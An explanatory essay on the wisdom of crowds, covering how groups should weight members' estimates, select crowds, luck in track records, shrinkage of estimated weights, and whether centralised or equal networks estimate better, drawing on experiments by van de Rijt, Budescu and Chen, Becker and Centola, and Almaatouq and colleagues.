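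The music market showed signs of the same correction, though it was less complete when popular songs were at the top of the list. Van de Rijt compared the ranking of songs in each world with their ranking among independent listeners, as a measure of quality. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 for early downloads to 0.78 for late ones, close to the 0.79 expected if people had ignored popularity. In the second, where popular songs were listed first, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the expected 0.75.

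Even the effect of deliberately false popularity rankings faded. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' popularity partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. They found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, but Van de Rijt's reanalysis shows that the worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs where the inversion favoured it. Among later participants in both worlds, the song that had fallen from first place to last was again ahead of the one that had replaced it, though in one world only by 75 downloads to 74.

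Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, songs and fictional election candidates. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false initial share of about 93 per cent. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, but later participants mostly chose the other option, and the false majority disappeared in all seven pairs. Here, the "better" option means the one most people choose without seeing others' choices. If most people would independently pick the wrong answer, the same process would lead a group back to it.

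Correction can fail when people's options are restricted. In another condition, participants could choose only between the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. If those two had picked the same option, the software made the choice for them. The worse option then took over in two of the seven pairs. People who find new sources only through their acquaintances face a milder version of this restriction. Correction can also fail if merely being ahead attracts choices, however small the lead. *The marginal majority effect* finds sizeable effects of this kind for most questions in van de Rijt's data and a later dataset. Displays that show who is leading but not by how much make such leads harder to overturn, because people cannot see when a majority is shrinking.

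Van de Rijt's rule also helps to explain Morgan and colleagues' results. Suppose a group has only two candidates to copy. The leader has received 60 per cent of past copying but is right only 60 per cent of the time, while her rival is right 75 per cent of the time. If people can see only one trial, the estimated weights imply that she attracts about 67 per cent of new choices, and her share grows until it levels off at about 85 per cent. If they can see ten trials, in which she was right six times and her rival eight, she attracts about 22 per cent of new choices and soon loses her lead.

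## How much weight do the best performers deserve?

The best performers usually deserve more weight than other members, but rarely all of it. The right amount depends on how much more accurate they are, whether members make the same mistakes, and how well the group knows who is accurate. A group that weights its members on poor evidence can do worse than one that weights everyone equally.

### The best weights when errors are independent

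Suppose that members' initial estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. If member i's errors have variance σᵢ² and she receives weight wᵢ, the group's weighted mean has an error variance of

Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ².

Moving a small amount of weight ε from member j to member i changes this by about 2ε(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). At the best weights no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for everyone. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ²:

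wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²).

The error variance is then 1/Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²). *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) proves the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

A member whose typical error (standard deviation) is half another member's deserves four times the weight. In the group of three, A's influence of 5/7 would be right only if B and C each had five times her error variance.

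In a hypothetical group of twelve, two strong members have a typical error of 5 and ten weaker ones have a typical error of 10. Averaging the two strong members' estimates gives a typical error of 3.5. Averaging all twelve equally lowers it to 2.7, because ten mediocre estimates contain a lot of information when their errors are independent. The best weights lower it only a little further, to 2.4. They give each strong member 22 per cent and each weaker member between 5 and 6 per cent, so the weaker members together still hold more than half the influence.

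### Shared mistakes and copied estimates

The table gives the mean squared error for the same group under two further assumptions. In the first, the ten weaker members all tend to guess 8 too high, perhaps because they read the same misleading article. In the second, nobody is biased, but one of the two strong members copies the other, so they always make the same error.

| Weights | Independent errors | Weaker members share a bias of +8 | Strong members make identical errors |
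|---|---|---|---|
| One strong member | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Two strong members, equally | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| All twelve, equally | 7.3 | 51.7 | 7.6 |
| All twelve, by 1/σ² | 5.6 | 25.3 | 8.0 |

With the shared bias, the equal average goes from far better than the top two to about four times worse. Even a fairly small shared bias among the weaker members, anything above about 2.7, would make it better to listen only to the top two. But the weaker members deserve some influence even with a bias of 8. The best split gives them about 14 per cent of the weight between them, which reduces the squared error from 12.5 for the top two alone to 10.7.

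Once copying makes the two strong members' errors coincide, their estimates together contain only as much information as one. The weights that were best for independent errors then do slightly worse than equal weights, because they count a single opinion twice. The pair's best combined weight falls from 44 per cent to about 29. This matters for groups that centralise, since high performers who can see each other's estimates may follow each other too.

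### Averaging a few good judges

Few groups know their members' error variances, but a ranking is enough to form a select crowd, which averages only the estimates of the members with the best records. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this method on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 participants and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. Select crowds of three to six judges almost always beat the judge with the best record, and they regularly beat the average of much larger crowds.

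A select crowd would be a mistake in the group of twelve if errors were independent, since everyone's average beats the top two. Real judges, however, often rely on similar information and make similar errors. If every judge has error variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors, averaging five judges reduces the variance by 40 per cent, and averaging fifty reduces it by 49 per cent. A group therefore loses little by leaving out most of its members, and it gains if it leaves out the less accurate ones. That fits the scatter-plot game, where dropping the weakest members helped until about four remained.

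Evidence from forecasting and games supports the same conclusion. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* analyses fantasy soccer, in which people assemble imaginary teams of real players. Small crowds chosen on past results later beat the larger crowd, and many participants would have done better by imitating one person with a good record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that prediction markets and polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and recommends that managers use small, select crowds.

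Small crowds may also suit people's intuitions. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about five forecasters of film attendance whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Most (67) expected the average of all five forecasts to be off by 30, as though averaging could only yield average performance. If the errors were independent and followed a normal distribution, the answer would be about 15. But distrusting averaging would have done the participants little harm here. The best forecaster alone would be off by 10, and the best weights, which give that person 68 per cent of the influence, would reduce the error only to about 8. When ability varies this much and the group knows who is best, one person can deserve most of the weight.

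### Weighting people by what they add

A good record may show only that someone answered easy questions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measured how much each judge improved the crowd. They scored the crowd's average forecast with the judge included, scored it again without the judge, and averaged the difference over all the events the judge had forecast. The crowd's score runs from 0 to 100. Suppose ten people give an event an average probability of 60 per cent, and it happens. The crowd scores 84. Without a member who said 90 per cent, it would have scored 81.2, so her contribution is +2.8. A member who said 30 per cent has a contribution of −2.6.

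Budescu and Chen first applied this to volunteers who forecast 104 current events on a website. They considered only the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events. About 220 of these had positive contributions, and the researchers weighted them in proportion to those contributions. To keep the test fair, they calculated the weights for each event from the other events only.

| Method | Mean score | Change in the gap to a perfect score |
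|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all 420 | 83.7 | – |
| Weights by contribution | 88.3 | 28% smaller |
| Equal weights for positive contributors | 86.5 | 17% smaller |
| Weights by past score, all 420 | 77.4 | 39% larger |
| Weights by past score, top 220 | 80.1 | 22% larger |

Most of the gain came from choosing the right people, and the rest came from weighting them unequally. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events, although they did worse on average for events about the economy. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) also showed the method's strengths using results from a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament.

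Weights based on past scores probably did badly partly because the volunteers chose which events to forecast, so their scores depended on how hard those events were. A judge's contribution compares her with others who forecast the same event. Contribution is also higher for people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong, and their errors are the least likely to match everyone else's.

The second test used professional forecasts of European inflation from 1999 to 2011. The whole crowd scored 57.9, barely above the 57.2 from a uniform forecast, which treats every outcome as equally likely. The six top contributors, weighted equally, scored 62.6. With fewer than three, the score fell below the whole crowd's. The number six is less certain than the general pattern, because Budescu and Chen found it by trying every group size on the same data. For economic growth, neither the crowd nor its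 best contributors beat the uniform forecast, so there was little expertise to give extra weight to. Expertise was also fairly specific, since 41 per cent of the forecasters had positive contributions for one indicator but not for the other.

### Showing people the best guess so far

These methods combine estimates from people who did not influence each other. King, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?*, studied how seeing a successful guess affects people's own guesses. They asked 429 people to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Some guessed without help, while others first saw the previous guess, a random earlier guess, the average so far or the best guess so far.

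*Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* (Yong, 2011) describes an experiment in which people guessed how many sweets were in a jar that held 752. The median guess was 751 among people who guessed alone, 795 among those who saw the best guess, and between 882 and 1,109 in the other three conditions. Seeing the best guess prevented very large guesses, and groups of about ten were then roughly as accurate as groups of 70.

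The experiment supports copying successful people over copying people at random, but not over independent guessing, which gave the most accurate median. Copying was also unusually safe in this experiment because the experimenters knew the right answer and could always display the guess closest to it. A real group would have to infer from past results whose guess was likely to be best.

### Luck in track records

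Those inferences can be badly wrong when records are short. Mannes and colleagues give an example from January 2006, when the *Wall Street Journal* published forecasts by about 50 economists and named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

If errors in the group of twelve follow a normal distribution and the group ranks members by total squared error, the top-ranked member after two rounds is one of the two strong ones only 44 per cent of the time. This is because there are ten weaker members, even though each is less likely to do well. The figure rises to 67 per cent after four rounds and about 94 per cent after ten. Longer records help a lot, provided that the same people stay accurate. Budescu and Chen found that about a fifth of the regular inflation forecasters were helpful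 in some periods and not in others.

In some settings, the very best records are worse evidence of skill than slightly weaker ones. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in 2012 with a simulated game in which a player's success depended partly on skill and partly on whether the previous attempt had succeeded. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that if players differ less in skill than in how much one success raises their chance of another, an early lucky break can outweigh skill. The top performers are then mostly people whose early luck led to further successes.

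A small example shows how the reversal happens. Half the players succeed 70 per cent of the time, whatever happened before. The other half repeat their previous result nine times out of ten, and the rest of the time they have an even chance of success.

| Successes in ten attempts | Chance for a skilled player | Chance for a streaky player | Share of such records held by skilled players |
|---|---|---|---|
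| 8 | 23% | 4% | 85% |
| 10 | 3% | 32% | 8% |

Someone who copied the methods of a player with a perfect record would gain that player's skill but not their run of successes, and could expect to succeed 52 per cent of the time. Copying a player with eight successes would raise this to 67 per cent. Denrell and Liu therefore advise learning from people with "high, but not exceptional, performance", as quoted in TIME's *Brilliant*.

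Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts in the US singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 were predicted to do best with their next single.

Luck does not always produce this reversal. If each result depends only on skill and independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance for everyone, a higher average score always indicates higher expected skill, though the expected difference in skill is smaller than the difference in scores. The scatter-plot game and the dot-judging experiments were closer to that case. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that the average skill of people who survive selection can first rise and then fall even when skill and risk-taking are unrelated. But a group that only judges new questions each round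 has more reason to worry about short records than about perfect ones.

### When estimated weights do worse than equal ones

Economists have long found that a plain average of forecasts often beats one weighted by estimates from past errors, although the right weights would beat the plain average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman consider when weighting by past performance helps and when it only adds noise.

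Much of the puzzle disappears once one counts the cost of estimating the weights. In a large crowd whose members are all equally accurate, equal weights are best. If the group instead estimates each member's variance from n past errors and weights by the inverse, it gives extra influence to people who happened to be lucky. With independent, normally distributed errors, this multiplies the expected squared error by about

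(n − 2)/(n − 4)

for n above 4. The penalty is 100 per cent after six rounds, 33 per cent after ten and 12.5 per cent after twenty. Real differences in ability have to be large enough to repay it.

A group can reduce the penalty by mixing its estimated weights with equal ones, which is called shrinkage. The table shows the resulting change in expected squared error, compared with equal weights, for a large crowd that has one strong member for every five weaker ones, like the group of twelve.

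| Past rounds | Estimated weights | Half estimated, half equal | Best mix (share of estimated weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +52% | +1% | −6% (24%) |
| 10 | +2% | −12% | −12% (48%) |
| 20 | −14% | −15% | −17% (71%) |
| Variances known | −24% | −18% | −24% (100%) |

After ten rounds, estimated weights do slightly worse than equal ones, but an even mix of the two achieves about half of the possible gain. Shrinking the estimated weights toward equal ones in this way reduces their noise while keeping some of their information. A group with a longer record needs less shrinking.

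A select crowd is a rough form of the same remedy, since it uses records to choose people but ignores smaller differences among them. In the inflation data, equal weights beat contribution weights once Budescu and Chen had narrowed the crowd to fewer than 16 people. People tend to give partners a nearly equal say, which harmed the pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues tested but may be less foolish when people know little about each other.

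### Confidence as a weight for each question

Weighting people by their records gives each person the same weight on every question, although most people know more about some questions than others. Suppose two people each have a typical error of 5 on half of all questions and 10 on the rest, independently of each other. Their records would look alike, so the group would weight them equally and have a mean squared error of 31. If they could tell how accurate they were on each question, the best weights would reduce that to 26.

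Confidence could supply that information. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues proposed a model of how pairs use it when choosing between two options. Each member receives a noisy signal x, whose sign points to one of the options, and expresses a confidence of x/σ, the signal divided by its typical noise. The pair adds the two values and follows the sign of the total. The pair's sensitivity is then

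(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2,

compared with 1/σ for a person alone. The pair beats its better member as long as the weaker member's signal is less than about 2.4 times as noisy. This would explain why pairs of similar ability gained from talking in earlier experiments while badly matched pairs lost. Adding confidences weights each signal by 1/σ instead of 1/σ², which gives the weaker member too much influence.

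The model assumes that people know how noisy their own signals are. In 2015, Gabriel Madirolas and Gonzalo de Polavieja used data from earlier estimation experiments to compare two ways of selecting a crowd. Selecting people who changed their estimates little after seeing others' made the group estimate much more accurate, but selecting by stated confidence did not improve it. Sticking to an estimate is still a weak sign of accuracy, though. Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, report correlations of only −0.12 to −0.19 between the weight people gave their own estimates and their initial errors on four politically charged questions.

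Following the most confident person works worst when a wrong answer seems obvious. In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people who had answered questions separately and, for each question, took the more confident person's answer. These answers were usually more accurate than those of the better member of the pair. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more likely to be wrong. Koriat concluded that people are more confident in answers that most others would also give, so confidence is a good guide to accuracy only when most people are right.

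*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) makes a similar criticism of voting. Votes favour widely shared, shallow information over specialised knowledge, and adjusting them for confidence does not reliably help. The paper proposes asking people for their own answer and for their prediction of what others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expect many others to say Philadelphia, while those who say Philadelphia expect most people to agree, so Harrisburg is more popular than predicted. The method needs no record of past performance, but it needs some members who know both the answer and the common mistake.

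### Does each member's best choice serve the group?

Even members who know exactly how accurate everyone is can weight each other in a way that harms the group. In the group of twelve, suppose each weaker member can consult one strong member. She minimises her own typical error by putting 0.8 of the weight on the strong member's estimate and 0.2 on her own, which reduces that error from 10 to 4.5. If all ten weaker members choose the same strong member, and the two strong members keep their own estimates, the typical error of the group's mean rises from 2.7 to 3.8. The group does worse because the ten, though individually more accurate, now share one person's errors. If five followed each strong member, the group's error would be 3.0, still worse than if nobody had listened.

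Rewards can strengthen this conflict. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes a group estimation task in which people paid for their own accuracy moved towards each other's answers, which made the group less accurate. Paying them for the group's accuracy kept their answers more varied.

The conflict disappears if members talk until they all agree, because each person's final error is then the group's error. Como and colleagues analyse this case for members who update by DeGroot's rule. Each member divides her attention among others in fixed proportions but chooses how much weight to keep on her own estimate. Como and colleagues prove that if members take turns choosing the weight that makes their own final estimate most accurate, the group approaches the best possible weights, which are proportional to 1/σ².

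The right level of self-confidence depends on how much attention a member receives as well as on skill, because a poor judge whom many people consult has to compensate by being easily swayed. In one example, four members have typical errors of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. The third is the least accurate but receives the most attention, and would hold 31 per cent of the influence if nobody kept any weight on their own estimate. In one simulation, the members settled on self-weights of 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.71, which reduced the third member's influence to about 19 per cent and gave the fourth, who was the most accurate, 32 per cent. The second member was the most self-confident, being less accurate than two of the others but receiving the least attention.

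A group can also get stuck when equally skilled members refuse to listen. If both strong members in the group of twelve ignore everyone, each has a typical error of 5. If only one began to listen, she would eventually adopt the other's estimate, which is no better than her own. Neither gains by listening first, though the group could reach a typical error of 2.4 if both listened. In the model, such deadlocks end because members who are indifferent between options choose at random, which real experts may not do. The proof also assumes that members know everyone's accuracy and self-confidence, and that their errors are independent and unbiased. It therefore shows that private and group interests can coincide, not that they usually do.

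Mahjabin and Baten's simulations suggest that individual and group interests overlap only partly. They used data from four earlier studies, covering 1,837 people and 60 questions, and gave some agents more "intellectual humility". These agents responded more strongly when others had better evidence, kept more weight on their own estimate when others had worse evidence, and paid less attention to whether others shared their politics. In the main analysis, groups of humble agents had 12.6 per cent less collective squared error, while individual squared error fell by 19.5 per cent and diversity by 6.9 per cent. These figures fit the identity linking the three quantities only if all are percentages of the same baseline. On that reading, about a third of the individual improvement came from members becoming more alike, which did not make the group's mean more accurate.

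The direction of the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The original participants gave no evidence for their estimates, so Mahjabin and Baten assigned each agent an evidence score that tended to be higher when its estimate was more accurate. They defined humility partly as responding well to that score. An experiment would have to show that humbler people can recognise better evidence without being given a score.

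## When do centralised networks estimate better than equal ones?

A centralised network can come closer to the truth than an equal one even if its most influential member wasn't chosen for skill. To study the effect of structure alone, researchers place the hub, the member most others follow, at random. Centralisation helps mainly when a few very high guesses distort the group's mean. The centralised network is then closer to the truth more often than the equal one, but its errors are no smaller on average.

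### Why the largest influence has to shrink

The simplest case favours equality. Suppose that members' initial estimates are unbiased and independent, with the same error variance σ². A group with influence weights sᵢ then has an error variance of

σ² Σᵢ sᵢ².

If one member keeps a weight of 1/3, she alone contributes σ²/9 to the group's error variance, where σ² is the error variance of a single person. The other members' terms can only add to this, so the group's variance stays above σ²/9 however many people join. In a group of 50 whose other members share the remaining influence equally, the variance is 0.12σ², six times the 0.02σ² of an equal group. With a million members it is still 0.11σ², while the equal group's variance is close to zero.

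The reverse also holds. No weight exceeds the largest one, s_max, and the weights sum to one, so

Σᵢ sᵢ² ≤ s_max Σᵢ sᵢ = s_max.

If the largest weight shrinks to zero as the group grows, the error variance does too. This is why Golub and Jackson find that a large group reaches the truth if and only if the largest influence vanishes. A leader whose weight stays at a hundred times the average does no lasting harm, because that weight still shrinks to zero as the group grows. But a small inner circle can do as much harm as a single leader. If ten people together keep a third of the influence, they add at least σ²/90 to the error variance in a group of any size. Golub and Jackson count such prominent groups among the obstacles to learning the truth. They also show that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

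The theorem assumes unbiased estimates. Averaging can't remove a shared bias, so the theorem doesn't show which structure is better when members share most of their error.

### Influence among equals

Exchanging estimates can also have drawbacks for equal groups. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. Between estimates they saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

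Lorenz and colleagues found that students' estimates converged when they could see what others thought, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, they counted how many of the 12 estimates were above the truth and how many were below, and took the smaller number, which is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if it is outside the range. Social information lowered this number by about one. Students also became more confident, so an outsider who consulted the group would have found more agreement and more certainty, but not better answers.

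The researchers conclude that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, but their data also allow a more favourable reading. The identity that links a group's error to its members' errors implies that if dispersion falls and the group's error stays the same, the members have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a later reanalysis of the data confirmed this gain in individual accuracy. Becker's simulations also suggest that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the accuracy of the group estimates.

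### Forty people around a random hub

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared equal and centralised networks. They recruited 1,360 people online and ran 13 trials, each with one equal network and one star, both with 40 members. In the equal network, everyone had four neighbours. In the star, a randomly chosen hub was the only neighbour of the other 39. The remaining 320 people worked alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in networks then revised their estimates twice, each time after seeing the mean of their neighbours' latest estimates, without knowing the shape of the network.

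The table shows the average error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the initial estimates. It separates the star networks' answers according to whether the hub's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal networks | 0.69 | 0.62 | −10% |
| Stars, hub on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 | −43% |
| Stars, hub on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 | +19% |

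Equal networks improved in 12 of the 13 trials, while groups of people who worked alone did not improve. As in the static scatter-plot networks, equal weights would have left the group's mean unchanged, but people with larger errors tended to make larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Becker still finds a correlation of 0.25 after allowing for inaccurate people usually being further from their neighbours' estimates. Equal networks improved most when their accurate members revised least. Accurate members therefore had slightly more influence, even though everyone had the same number of ties.

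In the star networks, the hub's initial estimate mattered far more than which members stuck to their estimates. The gap between the hub's initial estimate and the group's mean correlated at 0.92 with how far the mean then moved. Across all questions, the star networks showed no reliable improvement, because the hub was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth in 30 of 57 cases, about as often as chance would predict (figures from the supplement).

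The hub's weight was probably large. Among revisions that fell between a person's own estimate and what they saw, people gave their own estimate an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone in a 40-person star used these weights, the hub's influence weight would be about 0.44, compared with an equal share of 0.025. The groups' estimates were biased, because their means began about 0.7 standard deviations from the truth, whereas the mean of 40 unbiased estimates would typically miss by about 0.16. With unbiased estimates, the star would be far less accurate than an equal network. Here, most of the error was shared by the group's members, a case that Golub and Jackson's theorem leaves open.

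Choosing hubs by their past accuracy would hardly have helped with these questions. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that a person's error on one type of question correlated at only 0.03 to 0.04 with their error on another. In the scatter-plot game, by contrast, people with good records were worth following.

### How a few wild guesses favour a random hub

Centola favours less centralised networks, but others doubt that a network's structure can be good or bad in itself. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that whether social influence helps is an ill-defined question, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. In their 2022 paper on initial estimates, Almaatouq and colleagues applied this idea to a comparison of equal and centralised groups.

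Their model mixes one member's initial estimate, a₁, with the mean of all initial estimates, ā:

group estimate = ω a₁ + (1 − ω) ā.

At ω = 0 everyone counts equally, and at ω = 1 the hub, a randomly chosen member, decides alone. The researchers ask how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

Suppose 50 people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 100. Forty-five of them guess 90 and five guess 1,000. The plain mean is 181, which is 81 too high. If the hub has ω = 1/3 and is one of the 45, the group's estimate falls to about 151, and its error to about 51. A network with a randomly chosen hub therefore estimates better than an equal one nine times in ten, even if the hub has no special skill. This is because the five wild guesses always raise the mean, while a random hub is seldom one of the five people who made them.

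If the jar holds 300 instead, the equal group estimates better whoever the hub is. Its mean is still 181, which is 119 too low. A typical hub lowers the estimate further, to 151, and a hub who guessed 1,000 raises it to 454, which is 154 too high.

The general proof follows the first example. With 50 members and ω = 1/3, the hub is certain to help if she guesses at most β and someone else guesses more than 50β, where β is any number above 1.5 times the truth. The one huge guess puts the mean above β, and therefore above the hub's estimate, so she pulls it down. She cannot pull it below the truth, because two thirds of a mean above β is still more than the truth. If F is the probability that a guess falls below a given value, the centralised group therefore wins with a probability of at least

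F(β) · (1 − F(50β)⁴⁹).

For some heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large guesses are fairly common, this guaranteed probability jumps as the spread passes a critical value. In very large groups, it jumps from zero to a half or even one.

The proof requires guesses more than 75 times too high, but extreme guesses do occur in experiments. Lorenz and colleagues had to discard five estimates from a student who had apparently confused metres with kilometres, and whose figures were 1,000 times larger than the next largest. They discarded four more that looked like jokes, some apparently meant to see how far one person could move the displayed mean.

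Less extreme distributions can also favour a hub. Almaatouq and colleagues simulated log-normal estimates, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, so that most guesses are fairly low and a few are very high. With 50 members and ω = 1/3, the centralised group was more likely to estimate better when estimates were widely spread or tended to be too high, and the equal group when they were close together and tended to be too low. The log-normal shape is realistic for many questions. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports that for 84 per cent of 32 questions, a statistical test could not distinguish people's initial estimates from a log-normal distribution.

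### More wins, but no smaller errors

A centralised network can estimate better than an equal one most of the time without being more accurate on average. When the jar holds 100, nine out of ten possible hubs reduce the group's error from 81 to 51, but the tenth raises it to 354. Averaged over all possible hubs, the error is 81, the same as for the equal group, and the squared error is more than twice the equal group's.

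In the model, a random hub cannot do better than this, whatever the initial estimates are. Averaged over every possible hub, the centralised estimate equals the plain mean. The individual outcomes are scattered around that mean, so their average distance from the truth is never smaller than the mean's distance from it. The same holds for squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on how one measures success. A random hub suits a group that only wants to beat a rival's guess as often as possible, but not one that a single enormous error would ruin, such as a town estimating how high to build a flood wall.

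### What the earlier experiments show when pooled

Almaatouq and colleagues tested their predictions on four earlier experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. The published version covers 2,885 participants in 99 groups, who made 15,562 estimates on 54 tasks. For each task, the researchers calculated a number, R, from the initial estimates. R is near 0 if a normal distribution fits the estimates better, near 1 if a log-normal one does, and 0.5 if both fit equally well. For most tasks, the log-normal distribution fit better.

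Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates when R was high. Groups that had communicated had smaller errors than those that had not when R was above 0.5, and larger errors when it was below 0.5. Both relationships were highly significant, although the paper's counts don't quite match. It gives 678 observations for the first test but elsewhere reports only 582 group estimates made after social influence.

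The test is less direct than it sounds because it treats every group that communicated as centralised and every group that did not as equal. The researchers reason that communication always gives some members extra influence, because they are persuasive or stubborn. But this counts the equal networks of Becker, Brackbill and Centola as centralised, along with their star networks. The results therefore support the claim that the benefit of social influence depends on the initial estimates, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a star network estimates better than an equal one.

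A random hub can't explain the smaller errors on heavy-tailed tasks either, since in the model it never reduces the average error. The groups may have improved because accurate members held firm, as they did in the equal networks, or because people discounted wild guesses.

### Would a median or a log average do as well?

A group can limit the effect of a few wild guesses without giving anyone extra influence. In the first jar example, the median is 90, an error of 10. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, is about 114. Both are much closer to the true count than the plain mean of 181 or the 151 that a typical hub produces.

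For log-normal estimates, averaging logarithms removes the hub's advantage. The logarithms are symmetric around their centre, so a random hub is equally likely to lie above or below the group's average. Half of all hubs pull the average away from the truth, and some of the others overshoot. If closeness is also measured on the logarithmic scale, the centralised group is closer to the truth than the equal group less than half the time.

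The first estimates that Lorenz and colleagues collected show how much the choice of average can matter. The table shows how far each average was from the true value.

| Question | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | +1,337% | −28% | −29% |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border | +167% | −54% | −59% |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants, 2006 | +166% | −19% | −1% |
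| Murders, 2006 | +323% | −12% | −14% |
| Rapes, 2006 | +59% | −55% | −61% |
| Assaults, 2006 | +1,357% | −35% | −57% |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 per cent of cases, while the average on the logarithmic scale was closer in 77 per cent.

Neither alternative removes a shared bias, however. In the Swiss data, every median and every geometric mean was too low. High guesses can partly correct such a bias, but they have less influence on a median or geometric mean. Lorenz and colleagues noticed this when they showed students the arithmetic mean, which was higher than most estimates. Students then raised their estimates, and the geometric mean became slightly more accurate.

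The same thing can happen in an equal network, where the median moves towards the mean as members average their estimates. In 21 of the 24 counting tasks that equal networks completed, the initial mean lay between the median and the truth or beyond the truth, so this movement at first reduced the median's error. Over all tasks, the median's error fell by 12 per cent in equal networks and did not change reliably in star networks. Equal networks therefore still did better on average when group estimates were measured by the median.

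### Discussion as a centralised network

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) propose in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that informal discussion works like a centralised network because some people talk more or argue better than others, even though nobody assigns a hub. People who can exchange only numerical estimates can still gain influence by refusing to change theirs, but they have fewer ways to sway others. This could explain why some earlier studies found discussion better than exchanging estimates and others found it worse.

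They predict whether discussion will help or harm the group's estimate from φ, the share of members whose initial estimates lie on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, φ is also the chance that the most influential person pulls the mean towards the truth. In the jar example, φ is 0.9 when the jar holds 100 and 0.1 when it holds 300. Discussion should usually help when φ is above 0.5 and harm when it is below.

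The rule assumes that an influential person doesn't pull the group so far past the truth that its estimate ends up further off than it started. With ω = 1/3, this happens only if her initial estimate is more than six times as far from the mean as the truth is. With the weight estimated above for the hubs in the star experiment, the threshold is just under five times. The assumption is reasonable for most members but can fail for wild guessers, or when the mean is already close to the truth.

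Becker and colleagues first examined the same four experiments as Almaatouq and colleagues. Only one of these involved discussion, and none compared it directly with exchanging numbers, so Becker and colleagues ran a new experiment with both, choosing tasks in advance to cover a wide range of φ. Discussion increased accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others, depending on the initial estimates, while exchanging numbers had a fairly stable effect.

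A group can't calculate φ when it is making an estimate, because the calculation requires the true answer. It can calculate R from its members' estimates, but R shows only whether the distribution has a heavy tail, not whether the mean is too high or too low. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups could learn from experience, since similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions. A company that has often forecast its sales would know whether its average forecast is usually too high. It could also use that knowledge to correct the average without changing who influences whom.

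### Separating people, or choosing whom they hear

Another way to limit concentrated influence is to keep parts of a group apart. Oh, Peh and Schauf (2024), in *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence*, simulated agents who could respond to disagreement by adopting the average or majority opinion of their sources. Alternatively, they could keep their own opinion and replace the source who differed most with someone more like-minded, which rewires the network by similarity instead of performance.

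When agents strongly preferred to replace sources, the group split into echo chambers, with opinions uniform within each chamber but still varied across the group. Combining everyone's final opinions then gave an answer as good as combining their initial ones. When agents instead kept adopting their sources' opinions, they reached a consensus that was more accurate than a typical initial opinion but clearly less accurate than the combined initial opinions.

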